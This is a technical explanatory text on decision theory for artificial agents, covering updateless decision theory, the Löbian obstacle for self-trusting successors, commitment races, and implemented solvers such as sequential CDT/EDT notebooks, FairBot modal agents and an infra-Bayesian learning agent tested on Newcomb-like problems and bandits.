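In counterfactual mugging, *o* is "the coin landed tails and the predictor asks for $100". The agent's prior expected payoff is $4,950 given that it responds to *o* by paying, and zero given that it refuses. A UDT agent therefore pays, and it would gain nothing by rewriting its decision rule before the toss.

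A UDT agent still uses its sensors, though the name "updateless" suggests that it ignores what it learns. The delivery robot's best policy was "go on if cool, turn back if hot", and a UDT robot would follow it. In his reply to Soto, Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to avoid information.

The formula does not specify how to evaluate the condition that the policy has some output, which is again the problem of logical counterfactuals. In the Smoking Lesion, a literal reading could make the agent treat smoking as evidence of the lesion, as EDT does. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* avoids this by assuming that the agent has complete control over its source code, so the lesion cannot have affected any of it. The agent therefore ignores the correlation and smokes. A commenter who otherwise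 liked the explanation said that this seemed like cheating.

### From actions to policies

UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each observation separately, which can fail when several copies need to coordinate. Suppose two copies of a robot have displays reading "1" and "2". They earn 10 if one takes the hall and the other goes outside, and nothing if they take the same route. Their shared prior gives each robot a 60% chance of taking the hall, whatever the other does.

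Robots 1 and 2 each follow the formula and calculate that going outside is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and taking the hall is worth 4. They both go outside and earn nothing.

In 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues write the new version, UDT 1.1, as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; E_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

The robots now compare four policies. Sending both through the hall is worth 0, and so is sending both outside. The other two policies, "1 takes the hall and 2 goes outside" and the reverse, are each worth 10. The robots run the same program, so they break the tie the same way and take different routes.

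Copies can also fail to choose the same action when they should. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. Someone tells it when it is making the second choice, so the two choices follow different observations. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, UDT 1.0 calculates an expected value of $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. UDT 1.1 presses green both times. UDT 1.0 would also press green if the two occasions looked identical, because it would then choose one response for both.

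But choosing among whole policies can take a lot of computation. A robot with two actions and 20 possible sensor readings has 2²⁰ policies to compare, just over a million, and each additional possible reading doubles that number.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds or becomes a new program needs a reason to trust it. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that works the same way. They called such agents *tiling agents* because the same design should repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

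Suppose the delivery robot takes an action only if it can prove in arithmetic that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to install a faster planner that follows the same rule. The robot cannot check every action the new planner will ever take, or it would not need a faster planner. It needs a general guarantee that any action the planner proves safe really is safe.

Let *S* be the statement that a particular action is safe. The guarantee for that action is □*S* → *S*, and by Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves this only if it also proves *S*. The robot can therefore approve the planner only for actions that the robot could already prove safe itself. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as an agent's inability to form this kind of trust in agents that share its axioms.

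The robot could start with a stronger system, such as arithmetic plus an axiom that whatever arithmetic proves is true. It can then trust a planner that uses plain arithmetic. But the planner's system is weaker than the robot's, and the planner cannot approve a successor as strong as itself. If the robot starts with three layers of such axioms, it can approve a successor with two layers, and so on until no layers are left after three replacements.

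*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a different way around the problem. The first agent uses the second only as an assistant that proves theorems, and does not let it act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The delivery robot could then upgrade its theorem prover but not the part that turns proofs into actions.

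Another way to avoid the problem is to reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would trust them, and notes that a logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. Its author warns that the proof may have serious problems.

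### Theorems for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues give three theorems about UDT, which they call sketches. They say an agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify its later self.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns UDT 1.1. It assumes *policy fairness*, which means that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Suppose the robot could use a soldering iron to wire itself to turn back whenever the sensor reads "hot". It could also pretend to use the iron and still turn back whenever the sensor reads "hot". An observer could not tell these two policies apart, so they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart of this kind, without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

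They find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another. They want a theorem that satisfies Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, which requires that an agent can trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. UDT 1.0 is more suitable because it works out each response separately and may be uncertain about the others.

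The second theorem covers UDT 1.0, but it assumes the agent never gets into a coordination failure like the one with the two displays. Demski and colleagues say this amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their third theorem replaces that assumption with five others.

| Assumption | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes the response to one other observation, and that response is not a further modification |
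| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | Leaving the later response to a calculation that finds the best pair of responses is worth at least as much as knowing that pair and choosing it |
| Action coordination | The robot is certain that the response it would choose separately is also part of the best pair |
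| Knowledge of decision procedure | The robot is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but need not know which actions this will produce |

The proof compares a modification with leaving the later response alone. Fairness implies that forcing the robot to turn back is worth the same as pretending to force it and having it turn back anyway, which cannot be worth more than the best pair of responses. The third and fourth assumptions imply that the robot expects its later calculation to do at least as well as that pair, and the fifth implies that it knows its later self will carry out this calculation. The modification therefore cannot be worth more than the best option without one.

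The third assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to reason reliably about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues expect that even realistic theorems will have to limit which modifications the agent considers. A learning agent could never observe the full consequences of a permanent change to itself. The theorem shows only that the robot doesn't strictly prefer a modification, so an indifferent robot might still make one.

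Fairness is also doubtful. A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* thinks UDT is probably not reflectively consistent, because choosing a rule for one's later self is a different decision from the one the later self will make. Suppose a robot wires itself to cooperate with its twin. The twin may have no soldering iron, so the wiring could be weaker evidence that the twin will cooperate than an ordinary choice to cooperate would be. Fine-grained fairness would then fail, because forcing oneself to cooperate would have a different value from cooperating without being forced.

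Heat breaks policy fairness in a simpler way. A table of stored responses could reproduce the robot's behaviour exactly while keeping its processor cooler, so in the furnace hall the robot would have good reason to replace its planner with the table. The 2016 work on self-modification also assumes that such changes cannot affect an agent's percepts, and describes this assumption as reasonable only if something protects the agent's internals.

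Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, partly addresses this problem. He explains in *Understanding Trust project update* that the first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were certain, while the second gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Driving into the hall, for example, could disrupt it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the demanding third assumption by letting the agent's estimates fall short by an amount that averages out to zero as it learns.

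### Whether paying is rational

Many philosophers would say these theorems concern the wrong question. MacAskill and Schwarz distinguish acting rationally from being the kind of agent that does well. On this view, someone who sees the coin land tails may wish to be an agent that pays, but has no reason to hand over $100.

Their best-known examples concern functional decision theory, which also chooses whole policies in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one. The agent can see the bomb, but under the theory it should still take the left box and die, which MacAskill considers plainly irrational.

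A defender can point to the results of the whole policy. An agent that would take the left box sees a bomb there only when the predictor errs, and otherwise saves $100. Judged in advance, the policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). That is a good answer for a designer who will install the program in many agents, but it doesn't address MacAskill's objection, which is about the one agent looking at the bomb.

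In Schwarz's example, a man must decide whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under the theory he should have a child. But his father has already chosen, and people who follow the theory have worse lives than people who follow CDT. Defenders of functional decision theory would have to count people who were never born as even worse off.

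*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the updateless recommendations easier to accept by taking them out of decision theory. In this view, the agent pays the $100 because it is cooperating with its past self, much as one might keep a promise. The advice is the same, but this does not explain why an agent that never promised anything should care what its past self would have wanted.

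Dai raises a related problem about agents with selfish goals. Suppose a robot knows that someone is about to copy it. One copy will get a button and can either keep 10 for itself or give 15 to the other. The robot doesn't know which copy it will be, so a rule of giving has an expected value of 7.5 and a rule of keeping has an expected value of 5. Before the copying, it would therefore rewrite itself to give. But after the copying, a robot that cares only about itself would keep the 10. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that selfish values like these are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids the difficulty only by assuming that the agent doesn't have them, though humans apparently do. Kosoy replies that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so failing to do so is irrational.

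### Where the prior comes from

Demski judges procedures by their average results on calibrated problems, and by that standard none does better than UDT. But he acknowledges that while CDT and EDT agents need only their present beliefs, plus causal information for CDT, a UDT agent also needs a prior from which to judge its policies. The problem itself does not supply this prior, so UDT defines the best procedure for each problem but not a single procedure that is best for all of them.

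A bad prior can keep harming a UDT agent's decisions after new evidence arrives. Suppose the agent's prior gives equal probability to two predictors. One is the mugger, and the other pays $10,000 on heads only to agents that would refuse the mugger. The two rewards cancel out, so refusing is better by the $100 it saves. The agent then meets the mugger and sees overwhelming evidence that the other predictor does not exist. It still refuses, because it judges policies by its prior, in which both predictors were equally likely.

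The drawback is minor for an agent that already has a fixed prior, such as AIXI. For others, one proposal is *open-minded updatelessness*, in which the agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to choose priors. It still does not update the prior on ordinary observations. Kosoy accepts that the prior is subjective, like the choice of reference computer in Solomonoff induction, but Dai would find that answer unsatisfying.

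Some approaches let an agent update and still act as it planned. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Daniel Filan describes Kosoy's infra-Bayesian update as one after which an agent still wants to do what it had planned.

### Other agents and commitment races

The original puzzles have one agent and a predictor that follows fixed rules. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* says that UDT is meant for such cases and treats any other players as machines rather than agents with their own goals. Soto argues that this leaves most of the important problems unsolved.

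Suppose two robots from different companies meet at a narrow doorway. A robot that waits gets 1, a robot that goes while the other waits gets 3, and both get 0 if they collide. Taking turns would give each an average of 2. If a robot learns that the other always goes, its best reply is to wait, so a robot benefits from being known to always go. This creates a *commitment race*, in which each robot may want to commit to going before it learns what the other has done, and they collide if both do.

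Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that updateless agents do not avoid information. They decide in advance whether to let their actions depend on it, and Soto's objection concerns that decision. An agent that lets its actions depend on what the other robot does can avoid collisions, but the other robot can exploit it. Soto sees no rule for making this trade-off that works for every prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may make it differently and collide, even though each did what looked best from its own prior.

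One commenter suggests punishing aggressive robots just enough to make aggression unprofitable. If a robot goes with probability 0.4 whenever the other is committed to going, the committed robot gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, less than the 2 it would get from taking turns. The punishing robot averages only 0.6, when it could have had 1 by waiting. Soto replies that the other robot might have a different idea of a fair share and punish anyone who disagrees.

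Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts this because greater intelligence also makes the other agents harder to deal with. As a Go program improves, it becomes more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Soto accepts that practical solutions may work for the agents and beliefs that actually arise, and he agrees with a commenter who attributes the problem more to game theory than to updatelessness.

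Dai gives a case in which CDT does better than UDT. Suppose nineteen robots run UDT and one runs CDT, and nobody else knows which one. A supervisor pairs them at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each robot gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A UDT robot has an 18 in 19 chance of meeting another UDT robot, so its expected payoff is about 1.9 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it cooperates. The CDT robot defects and gets 3. It has good reason to decline an offer to rewrite it into UDT, because it would get only 2 as a UDT robot.

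A commenter compares the CDT robot to someone who knows they can get away with cheating while everyone else believes they can't. This explains the result but doesn't solve Dai's problem, which is that the rewriting test no longer favours UDT. Kosoy replies with an unfinished theory in which agents first demand the best outcome they can imagine and gradually lower their demands. Similar agents cooperate in the two-player dilemma, but very different ones may both defect. She argues that no theory can win every game. At the doorway, for example, a rock blocking the way would beat any sensible robot, and two robots using the best possible theory could only share the gains.

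Kosoy thinks progress since UDT supports the intuition behind it, though not any particular formula. Dai is still reluctant to lower his probability that UDT was a wrong turn. He remembers that it once seemed to solve several problems at once, before anyone knew how long the remaining problems would go unsolved.

### Being updateless about mathematics

The mugger could use a distant digit of pi in place of the coin. She asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, she pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been odd. Suppose the agent computes the digit and finds it is odd. An agent that is updateless about mathematics pays the $100, because it gave odd and even a probability of one half each before computing the digit.

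If the mugger uses a new digit each week, agents that pay earn $4,950 a week on average, as they do with the coin. But she could keep using the same odd digit. An agent that pays every time will then have lost $52,000 after ten years, for the sake of an impossible world in which that digit of pi is even. If she instead tossed a coin once and kept demanding payment, the agent would lose as much, but the coin could have landed the other way.

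It is also unclear how much mathematics the prior should contain. An agent needs some to compare policies. But Demski and colleagues point out that the policy that looks best on a logical inductor's first day would be practically arbitrary, because the inductor's early probabilities can be absurd. If the agent thinks for longer before fixing its prior, it may learn the digit and lose the benefit of being updateless. Soto adds that someone has to decide, at a particular stage of thinking, which computations to take into account.

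One participant in the discussion of Soto's essay proposes that the agent update on everything it computes but remain updateless about what it observes. More thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, and it would still pay after an ordinary coin toss. It would refuse to pay the mugger who uses pi, but the participant accepts this loss because such cases are probably rare. Soto doubts that computed and observed facts can be separated so sharply. He also worries that other agents will ignore the distinction and gain by committing themselves before they think.

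Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, which the predictor tosses several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. In one version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. The agent should then estimate the bias and, with the payoffs used here, pay if the chance of tails is below about 99%. In the other version, the predictor's payment on heads depends on how likely the agent would be to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of which tosses it saw. UDT 1.1 gets both versions right because it uses the evidence only when the predictor does too.

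They express the general idea by dividing expected utility among the possible observations:

$$E_p(u \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \varphi)\, E_p(u \mid \varphi, o)$$

Here *φ* is the statement that the agent responds in a certain way to one observation. If *φ* hardly changes the probability of any observation or the expected utility after the other observations, the agent can consider only its current situation. It then behaves like an ordinary agent that updates on what it observes. In counterfactual mugging, paying on tails raises the expected utility after heads, so the agent cannot ignore heads.

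Extending this to mathematics requires something to serve as an observation. Demski and colleagues use the agent's complete list of beliefs, so a policy assigns an action to every state of belief. But a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all those probabilities is longer than any statement that has one. The agent therefore has no probability for the "observation" it is about to make. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that assigns such probabilities consistently. It still does not provide the consequences of each response to a state of belief, which UDT needs in order to choose. Demski and Soto had earlier built a version of UDT on logical induction, but Demski and colleagues say that it is not very good and that it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

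## What existing programs do and which requirements they meet

Most of the theories described so far have not been implemented, but several people have written programs that solve Newcomb's problem and similar problems. A program may take one box because it derived that the prediction depends on its choice, or because a programmer wrote that dependence into the input. Evaluating such a program therefore requires checking its input as well as its answers.

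### Sequential CDT and EDT

Everitt and colleagues extended CDT and EDT to agents that act more than once, and Leike and Everitt published a Python notebook that computes the results. Every version values an action by adding up the utilities of the percepts that may follow, over a fixed number of steps:

$$V^{\pi}(h\,a) = \sum_{e} P(e)\,\big(u(e) + V^{\pi}(h\,a\,e)\big)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* the next action, *e* the percept that follows it, and *π* the policy the agent will follow from then on. The versions differ in how they calculate *P*(*e*), the probability of the next percept.

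*Action-evidential* decision theory conditions on the history and the next action. *Policy-evidential* decision theory also conditions on everything the agent plans to do later, including its responses to percepts it may never receive. *Sequential causal* decision theory intervenes on the next action and conditions only on the history. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy instead gives the same result, because an intervention provides no evidence about anything earlier.

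In all three, the agent treats its past actions as evidence. Suppose a causal agent in the kitten problem decides to stroke the kitten. While deciding, it assigns infection a probability of 0.5. One step later, the stroking is part of its history, and that probability rises to 0.8.

The two evidential versions disagree when the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent plans to leave any kitten alone, counts this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw that conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it pays for the doctor. The causal agent also pays for the doctor, and would stroke the kitten.

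The notebook takes a table of probabilities, a list of hidden states and percepts, a utility for each percept and a policy. It returns the policy's value as an exact fraction. For the one-step problems it gives the figures used earlier, such as $990,000 for taking one box under EDT. It also covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can first look inside the opaque box.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
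|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Under the policy-evidential rule, looking and then taking one box ties for the best score. But the agent would not carry out this plan, because once it saw the money, it would value both boxes at $1,001,000 and one box at $1,000,000, and take both. An evidential agent of either type can foresee this, so it refuses to look even though looking is free. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes regardless.

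In another problem, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made her prediction, because it values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, against $501,000 for refusing and taking both. The evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they refuse. The causal agent shows the reflective inconsistency described above, since it pays to bind its later self.

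Leike and Everitt supplied much of this result themselves in the notebook's input. In their table of probabilities, an agent that signs and takes one box receives $1,000,000 even if the hidden state is "empty". The payoffs already include the predictor's response to a contract, so the notebook does not compute it.

The causal version's choices also depend on how the designer defines the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that merging all the hidden states into one makes the causal version agree with the action-evidential one and leaves both evidential versions unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, this means treating the contents of the box as chance, and a CDT agent would then take one box. They know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

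The model must also give every action a positive probability, because the evidential agents condition on actions. A person chooses these probabilities, which need not match what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do not model the environment as containing themselves. When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent running the same source code, the opponent defects exactly when the agent does, but the paper's causal diagrams omit this connection because it is logical rather than causal.

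### Two smaller solvers

Alex Flint wrote a shorter Python program whose core implements CDT, EDT and a form of FDT in about 45 lines. It lists every possible world, computes the probability and utility of each, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. As with FDT on paper, the person setting up the problem must specify what depends on the agent's decision.

The first version could not represent observations. It could handle Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns nothing before choosing. It could not handle Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent decides whether to pay after seeing that it has reached the city, or the blackmail over the scandal, where the agent responds to a message. For the same reason, Flint could not add UDT, which chooses a response to each observation, and he asked other programmers how to do it.

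*Implementing Decision Theory* describes a more ambitious project, with a small language for writing decision problems, Python code for CDT, EDT and a rule labelled "UDT", and a simulator that runs each rule on a problem and records its calculations. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, each rule's record is about 100 lines long.

A problem in this language is a tree of possible events, with branches such as "probability 50%" or "Alice chooses 'defect'". A tree suits Sleeping Beauty because her bet on Tuesday exists only if the coin lands tails. The author did not know how to express that in the more common Bayesian network, where each event has one fixed node. Though small, the language also covers Transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging.

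The author also found that CDT and EDT are not fully defined until the programmer chooses a prior over the agent's own behaviour. In the Death in Damascus problem, for example, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is already waiting in whichever city he predicted it would choose. Suppose Death is always right. If the prior gives a 60% chance that the agent will go to Aleppo, the agent also thinks it 60% likely that Death is there, so CDT recommends Damascus. If the prior gives a 40% chance, CDT recommends Aleppo.

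The rule labelled "UDT" fails a more basic test because it defects against a copy of itself. Alice and Bob run the same procedure, and both know it. Alice chooses first, and Bob then chooses without seeing her choice. With the payoffs used for the two robots, Alice's calculation goes as follows.

1. Suppose Alice had committed to cooperating. Bob would know this and would defect, to get 3 instead of 2. Alice would get 0.
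2. Suppose she had committed to defecting. Bob would defect, to get 1 instead of 0. Alice would get 1.
3. Alice therefore defects.

Bob defects too, so each gets 1 when each could have gotten 2. The error is in the first step, where the program changes Alice's choice but works out Bob's separately, even though the same procedure produces both choices. The author says the rule is really "act as you would have committed to act", and suspects that it matches UDT and FDT in every problem the language can express with a single agent.

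The author considers three repairs. The first, a special rule for symmetric games, would work but be brittle. The second is to choose actions for all the agents together, so that each is satisfied with the result. This does not help if "satisfied" means that no agent would gain by changing its own action alone, because mutual defection is the only such result in the prisoner's dilemma. The third is to choose a response to each action the other agent might take, which is close to what FairBot does.

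### FairBot against FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. It is a *modal agent*, which means that its whole decision rule is a formula about what can be proved in arithmetic about the players' choices. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will.

Let *A* mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* mean "the second FairBot cooperates". Their programs make *A* true exactly when □*B* is true, and *B* true exactly when □*A* is true.

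1. Suppose arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".
2. Then it proves *A* and it proves *B*, so □*A* and □*B* are both true.
3. By the programs, *B* and *A* are then both true.
4. So if arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*", then "*A* and *B*" is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Each FairBot has its proof, and both cooperate.

The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill. Here it helps, because a proof that both will cooperate makes both cooperate.

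Published code for modal agents evaluates the formulas level by level, starting from zero, so it does not have to search for such a proof. It treats "arithmetic proves *X*" as true at a level if *X* was true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement of that form counts as true there. Here is the calculation for FairBot against a copy of itself and against DefectBot, which always defects.

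| Level | Does FairBot cooperate with FairBot? | Does FairBot cooperate with DefectBot? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 and above | Yes | No |

For any two modal agents, each column eventually stops changing, and if arithmetic proves only truths, its final value is what the agent would do. The code can therefore decide every match in finite time, whereas a literal proof search might never end.

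This works because the agents are simple. A person has to write each one as a formula, and the code cannot take two ordinary Python programs and determine whether they would cooperate. FairBot doesn't consider payoffs or compare actions. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets 2, although it could safely have got 3 by defecting. Everitt and colleagues cite work by LaVictoire and colleagues on these agents as an example of cooperation without earlier coordination. FairBot does better than the "UDT" solver in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, but a person chose FairBot's rule with this game in mind.

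### The infra-Bayesian agent

The solvers above cannot learn. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learner. It implements the worst-case reasoning that Kosoy's theory is based on, but not the part of the theory about which programs the universe is running.

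An infra-Bayesian hypothesis was described above as a set of probability distributions. In the program, each member of the set is an *affine measure*, which has a distribution *μ* over possible histories, a scale *λ* and an offset *b*. If *f* gives the total reward for each history, the affine measure values it at

$$a(f) = \lambda\,E_{\mu}[f] + b$$

The agent scores a policy by the lowest of these values across the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

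The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If it has reasonable probabilities for them, it takes a weighted average, as a Bayesian would. If it has no basis for assigning probabilities, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, it puts all the hypotheses into one set and prepares for the worst of them.

The offset matters when the agent observes something. A Bayesian who sees "hot" discards every history in which the sensor read "cool". The infra-Bayesian agent also stops considering what might happen in those histories, but it adds the reward it would have expected from them to the offset. If *L* is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, the update is

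$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)f)\big)$$

where *μ*((1 − *L*)*f*) is the expected reward from the discarded histories. The program then rescales the whole set, which does not change how the agent ranks its policies.

Suppose a robot's sensor reads "hot" half the time, and the robot can't assign probabilities to two descriptions of the factory. After a hot reading, the robot can go outside for a reward of 5 under either description, or enter the hall. Under the first description, it gets 10 after a cool reading and 2 for entering the hall after a hot one. Under the second, it gets 0 after a cool reading and 10 for entering the hall after a hot one.

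| Plan for a hot reading | Value in first description | Value in second description | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the hall | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 |
| Go outside | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

Before the reading, the robot plans to enter the hall if the sensor reads "hot". If the sensor does read "hot" and the robot discards the cool histories, the worst result of entering is now 2. Going outside is worth 5, so the robot abandons its plan. With the infra-Bayesian update, the first description gets an offset of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second an offset of 0. Every entry in the table then stays the same, and the robot enters the hall as planned.

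If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every remaining option and makes no difference, so the agent behaves like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machine arms. With the same starting beliefs and random numbers, this agent and a Bayesian one got exactly the same results.

An infra-Bayesian set can have infinitely many members, so the program stores only the corner points, from which it can calculate every worst case. The update never creates new corners. The program also considers only a finite list of policies, which may include random ones.

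### What the agent does in Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the clear box and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects the agent to take only that one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy *α* reads *p* and predicts one box with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor predicts one box, and another $1 whenever it takes both, so its expected reward is

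$$V(p) = 10\,\big[p(2\alpha - 1) + (1-\alpha)\big] + (1-p)$$

Each increase of 0.1 in *p*, the probability of taking one box, changes the agent's average earnings by 2*α* − 1.1 dollars, where *α* is the predictor's accuracy. The agent should therefore always take one box if *α* is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns an average of $9 and taking both earns $2. In simulations of 1,000 episodes for each accuracy, the program chose the best policy every time.

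Aryal and colleagues gave the program the table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that this left it nothing to learn. The program also passes its chosen policy directly to the simulated environment, so the predictor does not have to infer anything from behaviour. Because nothing about the setup is uncertain, worst-case reasoning makes no difference, and an ordinary Bayesian program that chose among whole policies using the same formula would get the same result.

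The paper argues that its agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas EDT takes one box without representing the causal structure. It also reports the best behaviour in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some versions of which require the agent to randomise. In every case, though, a person decided how the environment responds to a policy.

### What caution costs

The slot machine experiments test the worst-case reasoning. In one, an unknown process sets each arm's chance of a payout every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm because this guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm kept paying out more, since an adversary could be luring it there.

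Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities, and found that it did better in the worst case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered every allowed pair equally likely would also pull the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that a bad prior can hurt a Bayesian, which most Bayesians already accept.

In the *trap bandit*, the agent has to learn which of two arms is more likely to give a reward. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes loses the agent 1,000, which never happens in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm is which in the usual Bayesian way, but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything about the world.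 A "greedy" Bayesian always pulls the arm that currently looks best.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

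The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each pull of that arm loses 9.6 on average, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull. The Bayesian with the wrong prior thinks the trapped arm, which pays more, is worth about 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the other, and keeps pulling it until a catastrophe shows that the world is risky. Its median regret of 609.6 corresponds to about 63 pulls. A less greedy Bayesian, which picks each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best, did almost as badly with the same prior. Its median regret was 595.2.

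The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, its median loss over 100 pulls was 39.6, close to the maximum of 40 from always pulling the worse arm. That loss might be acceptable for a robot that no one can repair, but probably not for one that makes thousands of deliveries through a hall that is nearly always safe.

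The agent's caution also depends on which risks its designers thought to include. It would have treated the trapped arm as safe if Aryal and colleagues had not included risky worlds among its hypotheses. They describe the program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with few hypotheses and outcomes, in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next, so it could not plan a route through the factory.

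### Learning Newcomb's problem from experience

Most reinforcement learning programs get no description of the problem. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward that follows each action, updates the estimate after every trial and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. According to Aryal and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, 2021) studies such learners in environments where rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions.

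"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a value-based learner can only converge to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose actions are the best available given how the environment responds to that policy. The learner may therefore never converge to the policy that earns the most reward.

In the problem with $10 and $1, suppose the learner currently takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, without knowing what the learner will do in that round. The learner gets an average of 10*p* dollars on rounds when it takes one box and 10*p* + 1 dollars when it takes both. Taking both looks $1 better at every value of *p*, so the learner does it more often and the predictor fills the box less often. If the process settles, the learner always takes both boxes and gets $1 each time, although always taking one box would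 have earned $10 each time.

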